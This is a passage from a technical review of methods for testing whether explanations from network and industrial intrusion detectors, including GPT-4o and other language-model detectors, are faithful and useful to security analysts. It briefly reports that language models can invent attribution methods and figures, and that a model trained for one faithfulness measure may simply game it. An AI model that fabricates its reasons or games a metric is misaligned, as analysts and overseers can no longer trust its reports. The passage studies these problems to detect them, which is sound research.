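
The next table applies the first two tests to the alarm from the three-feature detector, whose limit is 0.50. Feature A is many small packets, B is long duration and C is port 80.

| Features cited | Score with only these | Sufficiency | Score without these | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
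| A and C | 0.40 | fails | 0.20 | passes |
| B and C | 0.20 | fails | 0.40 | passes |
| A and B | 0.90 | passes | 0.10 | passes |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | passes | 0.10 | passes |

A text that attributes the alarm to small packets and port 80 passes the necessity test, because the alarm disappears without the small packets. In the sufficiency test, those two features alone bring the score to only 0.40, so something else in the flow, which the text omits, must have helped to raise the alarm.

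All three pairs of features pass the necessity test, so a program that picked two features at random would always pass it. When a text cites two features, passing this test is therefore no evidence that the text reflects the model. Passing the sufficiency test is stronger evidence, because only one of the three pairs does so.

Neither test detects the error in the last row, where the text names port 80 as a reason although the port has no effect. A text that listed all 43 fields of a NetFlow record would always pass the sufficiency test, because the program would have nothing to replace. It would also pass the necessity test whenever the detector does not flag the reference flow. An operator therefore needs both tests, a limit on the number of cited features, and a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen features.

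Removing each cited feature on its own can reveal features that don't affect the score. Without port 80 the score stays at 0.90, so the text should not mention the port. But this extra check can also reject good reasons. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for either of two warning signs, and a flow has both. Removing either one doesn't stop the alarm, because the other is still there. A text that names only one sign passes the sufficiency test, because that sign is enough to raise the alarm, but fails the necessity test.

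Both tests use only the list of features in the sentence. "The alarm is due to a long duration and, to a lesser extent, many small packets" therefore passes both, even though the attribution ranks the small packets above the duration. The counterfactual test checks a specific claim about what would have prevented the alarm. The claim that a short duration would have prevented it passes, but the claim that a different port would have done so fails.

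### GPT-4o as a detector of attacks on power equipment

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete use of these tests on network traffic. The detector is itself a language model, which reads messages in Modbus, a protocol that carries measurements and commands between control computers and industrial equipment.

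A program reduces each message to six tokens, which give the direction, the function code (the operation requested), the unit addressed, the length, the time since the previous message and any error code. Lengths and times appear only as ranges, such as "B2" for a medium length. GPT-4o then labels the message "normal" or "critical" and gives a confidence value and a one-sentence reason. "Critical" covers everything sent during an attack as well as other safety-critical behaviour. GPT-4o was not trained for the task, but with a prompt containing some general rules and a few examples it was about 98 per cent accurate on two public datasets. It beat all four trained models on one dataset and came last on the other, where they reached 99.7 to 99.9 per cent.

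A second call gives GPT-4o the six tokens and the label already assigned, which it cannot change. GPT-4o must copy out the tokens that support the label and propose one token change that would reverse the label. To test the evidence, a program deletes either the copied tokens or all the others and has GPT-4o classify what remains.

| Test | All messages | Critical | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same with only the cited tokens | 95.64% | | |
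| Label changes without the cited tokens | 73.15% | 95.27% | 44.19% |
| Label changes after the proposed edit | 23.43% | | |

The figures in the first two rows fit a set of 298 messages, of which GPT-4o had labelled 169 critical and 129 normal. For the first row, Kong and colleagues also required that GPT-4o's confidence not fall.

The large gap between critical and normal labels probably comes from the prompt, which describes a safety-first policy. Suspicious tokens count strongly towards "critical", and routine tokens cannot outweigh them. A critical label therefore usually depends on one or two tokens, such as function code 129, which marks an error reply. If the program deletes them, nothing suspicious remains. A normal label depends on the absence of suspicious tokens, which deleting routine tokens doesn't change.

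The tests reveal little about the reasons for normal labels, because almost any part of a harmless message looks harmless. Badly chosen evidence would therefore pass the sufficiency test, and well-chosen evidence may fail the necessity test. Replacing tokens would work better than deleting them. If GPT-4o labels a message normal on the grounds that the message only reads a value, the program should change the read command to a write command and check whether the label changes.

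### What deletion does to a six-token message

Deleting tokens creates strings that no real message could produce, since every Modbus message has a function code. GPT-4o is prompted to treat undefined or malformed function codes as critical, so some normal messages may have become "critical" because a token was missing, regardless of what that token had contributed. The same effect would keep critical messages labelled critical, so the 95.27 per cent for critical messages is more convincing than the 44.19 per cent for normal ones.

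The messages are short, which also makes the tests easier to pass by luck. If GPT-4o labels a message critical because of a single token, three tokens picked at random from six will include it half the time, and will then pass both tests. If either of two tokens is enough to produce the label, three random tokens will pass the sufficiency test 80 per cent of the time and the necessity test 20 per cent of the time. With a 43-field flow record, three random fields would include a single decisive one only 7 per cent of the time.

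Kong and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens. Compared with these rough figures, the 95 per cent rate for critical messages suggests that GPT-4o picks out tokens that matter. The sufficiency result is harder to judge, because random tokens might have done nearly as well on the normal messages.

The missing comparison also weakens the evidence from the confidence values. Confidence fell by an average of 0.084 when the program deleted one cited token, 0.148 for two and 0.200 for three. Deleting more of a six-token message could well lower confidence whichever tokens the program chose. The values are also hard to compare when the label changes. If GPT-4o first outputs "critical" with a confidence of 0.95 and then "normal" with 0.80, the recorded fall is only 0.15, even though the label has reversed.

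The proposed edits reversed the label in fewer than one case in four, perhaps partly because a single edit often leaves other suspicious tokens in place. One example in the paper replaces function code 129 with 3, an ordinary read. In a genuine error reply, the error code would still be there, and the edited message would contradict itself. Kong and colleagues treat the edits as a diagnostic, not a main result, but an analyst who reads "with function code 3 this message would have been normal" will take it as fact. Since the program can test each edit with one more call, it should show only the edits that reverse the label.

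The deletion test also covered only the tokens copied out in the second call, not the one-sentence reason from the first. An operator who shows analysts that sentence because the tokens passed would be showing them untested text.

### Why a language model does not know its own reasons

GPT-4o, like an outside program, has to infer why it chose a label, because a language model keeps no record of its computation that it could look up later. The second call in the Modbus system starts from the six tokens and a label and computes an explanation anew, much as GPT-4 did when it was given a flow record and the word "malicious" without access to the detector. Using the same model for both calls makes a correct guess more likely, because it tends to flag the same things as suspicious each time. Asking for the label and the reason in one reply doesn't solve the problem, since the model generates the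 reason as further text, which need not depend on the same parts of the input as the label.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) illustrates this with three language models that had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, score how much each field mattered, and state how they had arrived at the scores. None ran a real attribution method. Claude described its scores as rough judgements, and ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods that the researchers could not verify. Llama 3.1 named different methods for different records in the same dataset, including a version of SHAP or LIME. A security team that asks a language-model detector for SHAP values may therefore receive numbers that the model made up.

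*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares SHAP values for language models with the models' own statements about each feature. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters estimated from 21 features whether borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers also asked each model whether each feature would help an application, harm it or make no difference. They computed SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model calls per loan.

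All three models generated statements that a high debt-to-income ratio harms an application. For Gemma 2, however, the SHAP values at high ratios were positive, so they counted towards repayment. For the lender's risk grade, the models' statements matched their SHAP values. The comparison is limited because the models gave one general direction per feature instead of a reason for each decision, and because the SHAP estimates used only four random orders and five reference points. Some of Gemma's mismatch could be estimation error. Raising the debt ratio in a sample of loans and running Gemma again would show more directly how the ratio affects its output.

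The same study shows that a sensible-sounding claim about the direction of an input's effect can be wrong for another model. A high interest rate moved the predictions of all three language models toward default, as most people would expect. It moved the predictions of LightGBM, a model made of decision trees that predicted repayment more accurately than any of them, toward repayment.

### Whether such tests measure faithfulness at all

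Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another. If the label changes when it should, the model's statements fit its behaviour. But a model could use different internal computations for the label and the explanation and still produce outputs that fit together.

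To support the objection, they ran existing tests on the same 11 language models, and the results varied widely. On one task, a Llama 2 model scored between 1 and 65 per cent, depending on the test. The lowest score came from a test that adds a hint at a wrong answer to the input. An explanation fails this test if the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation does not mention the hint. GPT-2, by far the oldest model, scored 100 per cent because hints did not affect its answers, so a model that ignores most of its input can look perfectly faithful on this test.

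Their own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the meaning of the input unedited and compares what influences the answer with what influences the explanation. It works in four steps:

1. SHAP computes how much each input token contributed to the answer. To do this it hides tokens and observes how the answer's probability changes.
2. SHAP does the same for every token of the explanation.
3. A program divides each contribution by the sum of all absolute contributions, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, and averages these ratios over the output tokens. This gives one list of numbers for the answer and one for the explanation.
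4. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the function code, the time gap and the error code for a Modbus message contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the label, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation. The score is only (0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07) / 0.54, or about 0.33, because the label depends mainly on the function code and the explanation mainly on the error code.

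Explanations written after the answer had low average scores on the three main tasks, between −0.19 and 0.25. Models tuned for conversation usually scored higher than their untuned versions. Testing one example took about four minutes, so a centre with 10,000 alerts a day could check only a small sample.

Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's workings, not that it measures faithfulness. CC-SHAP also doesn't check what the text means. An explanation that wrongly presents function code 129 as harmless may depend on that token as heavily as a correct explanation does, and would then get a similar score. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, nevertheless defines faithfulness as this kind of agreement between two attributions, so readers should check which meaning a published score uses.

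In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations, using faster attribution methods than SHAP. They had two small Llama models write five explanations for each answer. For one model answering common-sense questions, the rank correlation between the two attributions averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Agreement was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so a detector's accuracy does not indicate how well its explanations match its decisions.

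Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer explanations with higher agreement. The improvement carried over to new subjects but not to a different attribution method. The models may have learned to satisfy one measure, so an operator who trains a detector this way should test it with a different one.

### Predicting the next decision

One reply to the objection is that users mostly need to know how a model will behave, and a text that helps them predict this is useful even if it does not describe the internal computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A language model classifies a short record, such as a patient's details, and explains its answer. A second model sees a similar record and predicts how the first will classify it, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of avoidable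 mistakes that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 per cent.

The changed inputs are real records from the same dataset that differ from the original in at most two features. This avoids the impossible strings that deletion creates and can show whether an explanation covers features that act together. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that language models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

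This is the best evidence so far that a language-model detector's own reasons are worth showing. The inputs were short lists of features with a yes-or-no answer, which resemble flow records more than the inputs in most research on the subject do, although none came from a network. But even the best explanations left about two thirds of the mistakes in place. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation misled all five predicting models. For income estimates, the risk was highest when the changed feature was education or occupation, which are among the most relevant facts. Similarly, a detector's explanations might be least reliable about the fields that most affect its decisions.

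A test of behaviour is therefore enough for an operator who wants to know what the detector would do with a corrected record. It does not show how the detector computes its output, so the objection still holds for anyone who wants to know that. The tests are more useful for rejecting texts than for approving them. If a change does not cancel the alarm when the text says it will, the text is wrong regardless of how the detector works internally.

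*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model's output can vary from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence for or against an explanation. Kong and colleagues set GPT-4o to vary as little as possible, which makes their tests easier to repeat. With other settings, a program should first classify the unchanged message several times. If the label changes in 10 per cent of those runs, a change after deletion may be just the usual variation.

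### Reports on encrypted traffic

*Multimodal Reasoning with LLM for Encrypted Traffic Interpretation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents mmTraffic, a system that identifies the application or malware behind a connection and writes a short report with evidence. These reports would need such tests before an analyst could treat them as reasons for the classification. A neural network converts parts of up to ten packets into vectors. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters then writes the report, beginning with the name of the class. The researchers trained both parts together, so the language model receives information from the traffic, not just a finished label.

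The weak point is the reference reports it learned from, which don't record why the neural network chose a class. A program built them from measured properties of the bytes, the true class and a knowledge base in which Claude Opus had described each class. Each report therefore combines facts about the connection with general facts about its class.

Several sample reports show the effect. For a connection from the Geodo malware, mmTraffic names the right class but cites "low zero-padding" and a sustained transfer of data, whereas the reference report describes high padding and a short connection with little data. mmTraffic's report also states that Geodo, unlike another type of malware, sends spam. The same statement appears in its report on a connection from different malware that it had mistaken for Geodo, so the statement evidently comes with the class name, whatever the packets contain.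 A report on a video connection gives the throughput as 49.8 megabytes per second in one field and 498 kilobytes per second, a hundredth of that, in another.

Such errors have little effect on the scores. Two of the scores measure similarity to the reference reports, and the others check whether a report contains certain keywords, a number or the name of a protocol. The contradictory throughput figures would pass the check for a number. mmTraffic named the right class in only 64 per cent of cases on a dataset of 120 websites, its lowest accuracy across six datasets, yet its descriptions there were the most similar to the references. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores respond poorly to a wrong class, but argue that an analyst can notice a mistake by comparing the evidence with the raw traffic. An analyst can check the padding this way, but cannot confirm from ten packets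 that the sender also distributes spam.

The researchers report no test in which they changed the traffic and checked how the report changed. Two such tests would be fairly simple. First, a program could keep the connection the same and force the report to begin with a different class. Any evidence that changes with the class name depends on that name and should not be presented as an observation about the traffic. Second, the program could keep the class the same and substitute a real connection with much more padding. If the report still described the padding as low, the analyst would know to ignore that line.

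## Finding out whether readers understand the text

A text can match the attribution, pass every test on the detector and still mislead readers about the decision. For example, the words "the rule covers 11 to 40" in the template text about the three-question tree may lead a reader to think that 50 small packets would have prevented the alarm. Only a test with readers can show how many make this mistake.

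Researchers often only ask readers whether a text is clear or useful. The answers show whether readers like the text, but not whether they understand the decision or handle the alert better.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the text | Ratings of clarity, quality or usefulness | Whether the reader learned anything true |
| Understanding the decision | Questions about what the detector would do with a changed flow | Whether the reader can tell a good decision from a bad one |
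| Deciding better | Share of alerts handled correctly, and time taken | Which part of the text helped |

In the credit study by Forrest and colleagues, people who read the text rated their understanding higher than people who read the table, but they identified fewer of the inputs that counted in favour of credit. Readers who do understand an explanation can still make a bad decision. For example, an analyst may know exactly which features triggered a false alarm and escalate it anyway.

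### A quiz made from the decision tree

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues proposed measuring understanding with a quiz that a program generates from the decision tree. The program merges the conditions on a flow's path into a range for each feature, then writes questions about what would have happened with a different value. In their example, a tree identifies iris species, and a flower with petals 0.9 centimetres wide follows a path that covers widths from 0.8 to 1.75. Readers judge whether the outcome would have been the same with a width of 0.5, answering "true", "false" or "unsure".

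The three-question tree shows how to write and score such questions. The flow has 17 small packets and lasts 300 seconds, and the tree labels it malicious. As before, flows with more than 40 small packets reach a neighbouring leaf that is also labelled malicious, and the tree labels short flows harmless.

| Question | What the tree does with the changed flow | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With 50 small packets and everything else the same, would the label still be "malicious"? | More than 10 small packets: yes. Longer than 60 seconds: yes. At most 40 small packets: no. The neighbouring leaf is labelled "malicious". | Yes |
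| With a duration of 30 seconds and everything else the same, would the label still be "malicious"? | More than 10 small packets: yes. Longer than 60 seconds: no. The leaf is labelled "harmless". | No |

Someone who has read "the rule covers 11 to 40" will probably answer "no" to both questions and get one point out of two, while someone who has read the corrected text, with "more than 10", can get both right.

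The program has to run the tree to find the correct answers. If it treated every value outside the range as changing the outcome, it would mark "no" as correct for the first question and give credit for the misunderstanding. It should also choose the changed values so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Otherwise a reader who always gives the same answer could score well without reading anything.

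This kind of quiz does not need a human-written explanation of the model, and it works for any detector that the operator can run on changed records. If the detector's features interact, some questions should change two features at once.

### What the quiz scores show

Ziems and colleagues used the quiz to compare their template texts with texts by GPT-4. They limited the tree to a depth of four and picked ten flows at random from the NF-BoT test data. Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, answered the questions and rated the texts.

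| | Template text | GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score out of 25 | 12.4 | 17.3 |
| Standard deviation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Texts rated high for quality | 30% | 52% |

Guessing between "true" and "false" would give an average of 12.5, so the template readers did no better than chance. This does not prove that they learned nothing, because "unsure" counts as wrong. A reader with 12 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 10 honest doubts gets 12 points, slightly fewer than someone who guesses every answer. A fairer score would be

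net score = (right answers − wrong answers) / questions

This gives the careful reader 0.36 and the guesser an average of 0.

The difference of 4.9 points is large, but the scores for each kind of text also vary widely. If two separate groups of ten people had taken the quizzes, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in eleven. The same ten people answered questions about both kinds of text, so comparing each person's two scores would show more clearly whether the difference is due to chance, but the paper reports neither that comparison nor any significance test. It also gives an overall score of 30.4 out of 50, although the scores for the two kinds of text, 12.4 and 17.3, add up to 29.7.

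GPT-4's prompt contained the whole tree, while the template text described only the path the flow took. Quiz questions cover what happens when a flow leaves that path, so GPT-4 could have included facts that the template text lacked. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than better wording. A fairer comparison would use a template that also states the result of changing each condition.

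The paper does not state whether both quizzes covered the same flows. If they did, the evaluators could have learned from the first quiz, and if they did not, one quiz may have been harder than the other. The evaluators took no quiz without a text, so nobody knows how many questions they could have answered from their own knowledge of attacks. All the evaluators had technical backgrounds, although the texts were meant for people who know nothing about machine learning.

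Ziems and colleagues also claim that quiz scores correlate strongly with readers' preferences, but they report no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is that the GPT-4 texts did better on both. With only two kinds of text, any two measures that favour the same kind will seem to agree. To support the claim, they would have to show that evaluators who preferred a text more strongly also understood it better, or that the best-liked texts led to the highest quiz scores.

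The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested one 2023 model on a very small tree. The paper already reports that GPT-4's explanations got worse as trees grew deeper. But quizzing readers still seems a better test of understanding than asking them whether the text was clear.

### Readability and overlap with reference texts

A quiz takes up people's time, so many studies score the text with a formula instead. Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read from the lengths of its sentences and words. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, gives a US school grade:

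grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The readability formula gives "Long duration made the score higher" and "Long duration made the score lower" the same grade. An operator can use it to spot text that is too dense for someone in a hurry, but a low grade is no evidence that readers understand the decision.

Other measures compare the text with a reference, usually an explanation written by a person. One of these, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that appear in both. In its simplest form, the score is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the text.

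| Text | Shared words | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many small packets lowered the score most." | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | No |
| "The alarm came mainly from the number of tiny packets." | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | Yes |

BERTScore would rate "tiny" and "small" as similar in meaning. But language models also tend to represent "raised" and "lowered" as similar, because the two words occur in similar sentences. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the attribution tables, the similarity between the resulting texts and human-written ones hardly changed. Cedro and Martens also object that reference explanations rarely exist in practice.

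### Measures of narrative quality

Some common scores need no reference text because they use only the words of the explanation being scored. In April 2026, Cedro and Martens showed how little these scores reveal by comparing a real narrative about a credit decision with an explanation they wrote to have no content. The empty explanation includes the claim that "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction".

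| Measure | Real narrative | Empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.10 | 17.37 |
| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Share of words that are verbs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Share of connecting words | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The empty text has the better score on three of the five measures and comes fairly close on the other two.

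Cedro and Martens propose seven new measures, which are meant to distinguish a connected narrative from a list of features. One calculates how much the perplexity rises when a program shuffles the sentences, since the order should matter more in a narrative than in a list. Another combines variety with predictability:

fluency and diversity = (share of distinct two-word sequences)² / ln(perplexity)

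The other five start from how quickly the text becomes predictable as a language model receives more sentences. A fitted curve gives a number r between 0 and 1, with lower values for faster progress. The program divides r by the square of a share, such as the share of verbs or connecting words. For the cause-and-effect measure, c is the share of the text made up of expressions such as "because" and "as a result":

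cause and effect = r / c²

Lower scores are better. On six datasets, the seven measures separated template texts from texts written by language models more consistently than the older measures did. The paper never applies the seven measures to the empty text, but its figures let readers work out two of the scores. The empty text and the real narrative both score 0.31 on fluency and diversity.

The empty text scores better than the real narrative on cause and effect. The real narrative contains one causal expression, "as a result", which gives a c of 0.026 and a score of about 223. The empty text has seven such expressions in 64 words, so its c is about 0.14, and its score would be about 51 even with the worst possible r of 1. A text that explains nothing can therefore score better than a real explanation if it contains enough causal expressions.

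None of the seven measures compares the text with the attribution or the model. XAIstories, a system that ranked near the top on these measures, wrote one of the paper's sample texts about an applicant whom the model classified as a good credit risk. The large credit amount counted against the applicant, and the age of 22 was the strongest point in favour. The text suggests that the amount may signal confidence in repayment and treats the age as a possible concern, so it reverses the effects of the two most important features. Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they have not tested the measures with readers on a large scale. For now, an operator could use the measures to notice that texts have become repetitive, but not to choose the text that best explains a decision.

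### Language models as judges

Unlike formulas based on word counts, a language model can assess the content of a text. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge the output of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods. The model was prompted to take the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (whether the explanation helps someone take the right next step). The study produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

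To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. The main comparison covered four explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between the people's ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.693, which the paper describes as strong.

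This figure may be weak evidence of whether the judge can pick the better of two texts. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also score explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even when people and the judge disagree about which explanation is clearest. Calculating the correlation separately for each quality avoids this problem, but the results vary widely: 1 for simplicity and for transparency, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, and two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24.

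The study also compared the judge's faithfulness ratings with technical tests of SHAP and LIME. One test removes the most important features in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. The ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with its results, so explanations that identified influential features did not get higher ratings. The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.66 to 0.75) with stability, which measures how similar the attribution stays when the input changes slightly, but a stable method can still be wrong.

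GPT-5.4 could not run the model whose explanations it was rating, but the prompt named the type of model and the explanation method. The method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have based its ratings more on SHAP's reputation than on the explanations themselves. The researchers could test this by presenting the same values under another method's name. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the link between faithfulness ratings and stability may partly reflect SHAP scoring higher than LIME on both. They recommend using the judge to screen large numbers of explanations, but not to replace human evaluation.

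Judging a text is easier when there is a description of what happened to compare it with. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built 51 scenarios from computer logs, which record events such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening. Five language models searched the logs for attacks and explained their findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each explanation of a correctly identified attack with a description of that attack and scored it from 1 to 5. The average scores for the four types of task ranged from 3.79 to 4.64.

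Two of the researchers also rated 30 of the explanations. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.409 between the two researchers and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus. The judge's score was within one point of the consensus for 28 of the 30 explanations and was 0.2 points lower on average.

The judge was thus about as consistent with people as people were with each other, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for approving individual texts. A small average difference can result from scores that are too high for some texts and too low for others, and it is easy for the judge to score within one point of people when most texts deserve a 4 or a 5. The judge also needed a description of the real attack, which an operator does not have when an alert arrives.

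### Convincing reasons for false alarms

The scores in the log study cover only explanations of real attacks, but the models also raised many false alarms and gave reasons for them. On one set of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections and GPT-5 flagged 12. Newer models may well do better.

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, many of the models' reasons relied heavily on names. For example, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a script, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described this as the "most damning evidence" of an attack. In 17 cases, the reasons often cited a suspicious sequence of events. The researchers also checked whether the reasons were factually consistent with the logs. An analyst who looked up the "clear_logs" task would find that it had that name and ran when the text said it did. Checking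 the facts therefore does not protect the analyst from accepting a wrong conclusion drawn from them.

Over-trust means accepting an alert or a reason more readily than its accuracy justifies. Fluent text could cause it because a specific, well-written reason looks like the result of an investigation. The log study did not test this risk because it did not measure how analysts reacted.

Alert fatigue probably makes the risk worse. Ndichu and colleagues define fatigue as beginning when at least one of three quantities exceeds the site's acceptable limit: the share of harmless alerts that analysts treat as malicious, the share of alerts on which they make no decision, or the fall in their accuracy during a shift. Under pressure, analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity or rely too much on a tool's severity score. An explanation could become another shortcut if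 analysts accept its first sentence and move on.

Because real attacks are so rare, small effects on how analysts handle false alarms add up. At the organisation where about 0.01 per cent of alerts were linked to attacks, 10,000 alerts would contain about one attack. If analysts escalated 2 per cent of false alarms without a text and 5 per cent with a text, needless escalations would rise from about 200 to about 500, while the text could help analysts catch at most one more attack.

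The text also has to fit the software that analysts already use. Security centres typically collect alerts from many sources in one system. If each explanation is in a separate dashboard and takes 20 seconds to open, opening 500 of them takes almost three hours, not counting reading time. The explanation should appear beside the alert, with the fields it cites. An operator should also ask the analysts themselves whether the text helps, since Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts and managers disagree about how effective their tools are.

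Evidence on analysts' decisions is scarce. Only a small part of the 87 core studies in that survey come from working security centres. One of these is a randomised trial of Microsoft Security Copilot, a language-model assistant, and the survey classes the trial as vendor or preprint evidence. In studies closer to explanations of network alerts, seven analysts rated PAIEL's texts, and the study of 45 analysts recorded what they asked GPT-4. Neither result shows whether analysts handled more alerts correctly. Besides investigation time, the survey recommends measuring workload and resistance to instructions that an attacker hides in the data. An operator who wants to know whether explanations improve decisions will probably have to run a test.

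### A small study with deliberately wrong explanations

A useful study could involve 24 analysts and 24 recorded alerts, half of them real attacks and half false alarms. Recorded alerts have known answers, and no live decision depends on the outcome. Each alert exists in three versions:

- the record and the attribution table without a text
- the same with a text that has passed all the checks
- the same with a text that contains one planted error

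Each analyst sees every alert once, with four attacks and four false alarms in each version. Three groups of analysts receive the versions in rotation, so a difficult alert affects all versions equally. Half the analysts in each group take part at the start of a shift and half at the end, which gives a rough measure of how fatigue changes the results.

Some planted errors should be detectable from the record, such as "300 minutes" for a flow of 300 seconds. Others should be detectable only from the attribution table, such as a feature that lowered the score but appears in the text as a reason for suspicion. If analysts catch the first kind but miss the second, the table on their screen is not helping them.

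For each alert, the analyst dismisses or escalates it, names the next thing to check and marks any sentence that seems doubtful. The next check matters because an analyst can escalate a real attack for a false reason and then investigate the wrong machine. The software records the time taken.

The quiz should come in a separate round afterwards, with six new alerts and two questions about each. Questions after every alert would make analysts read the later texts more carefully than they do at work. Participants should rate the texts last. The researchers should get ethics approval, warn participants that the texts may be wrong, as they would with any real tool, and reveal the planted errors at the end.

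The main results are two differences in the share of correct decisions:

benefit = share with checked texts − share without a text

harm = share without a text − share with faulty texts

Suppose analysts decide correctly in 70 per cent of cases without a text, 80 per cent with a checked text and 55 per cent with a faulty one. The benefit is 10 percentage points and the harm is 15. In everyday use, some texts will be right and others wrong, so the texts improve decisions on average only if the share of faulty ones stays below

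benefit / (benefit + harm) = 10 / (10 + 15) = 40 per cent

If the benefit were only 2 points and the harm 30, the limit would be about 6 per cent. The operator can have a person review a sample of the texts that passed the automatic checks and compare the share that are faulty with this limit.

With 24 analysts, each version gets 192 decisions, so the study could easily miss differences smaller than about 12 percentage points. The operator should calculate the results separately for attacks and false alarms, because half of the alerts in the study are attacks and almost none are in practice. If checked texts lead analysts to escalate both more attacks and more false alarms, the texts have made them more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

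A larger study could add a fourth version with a text that explains nothing, like the one by Cedro and Martens. If analysts escalate more false alarms when they get this text, its presence alone is enough to raise their trust in the alert.
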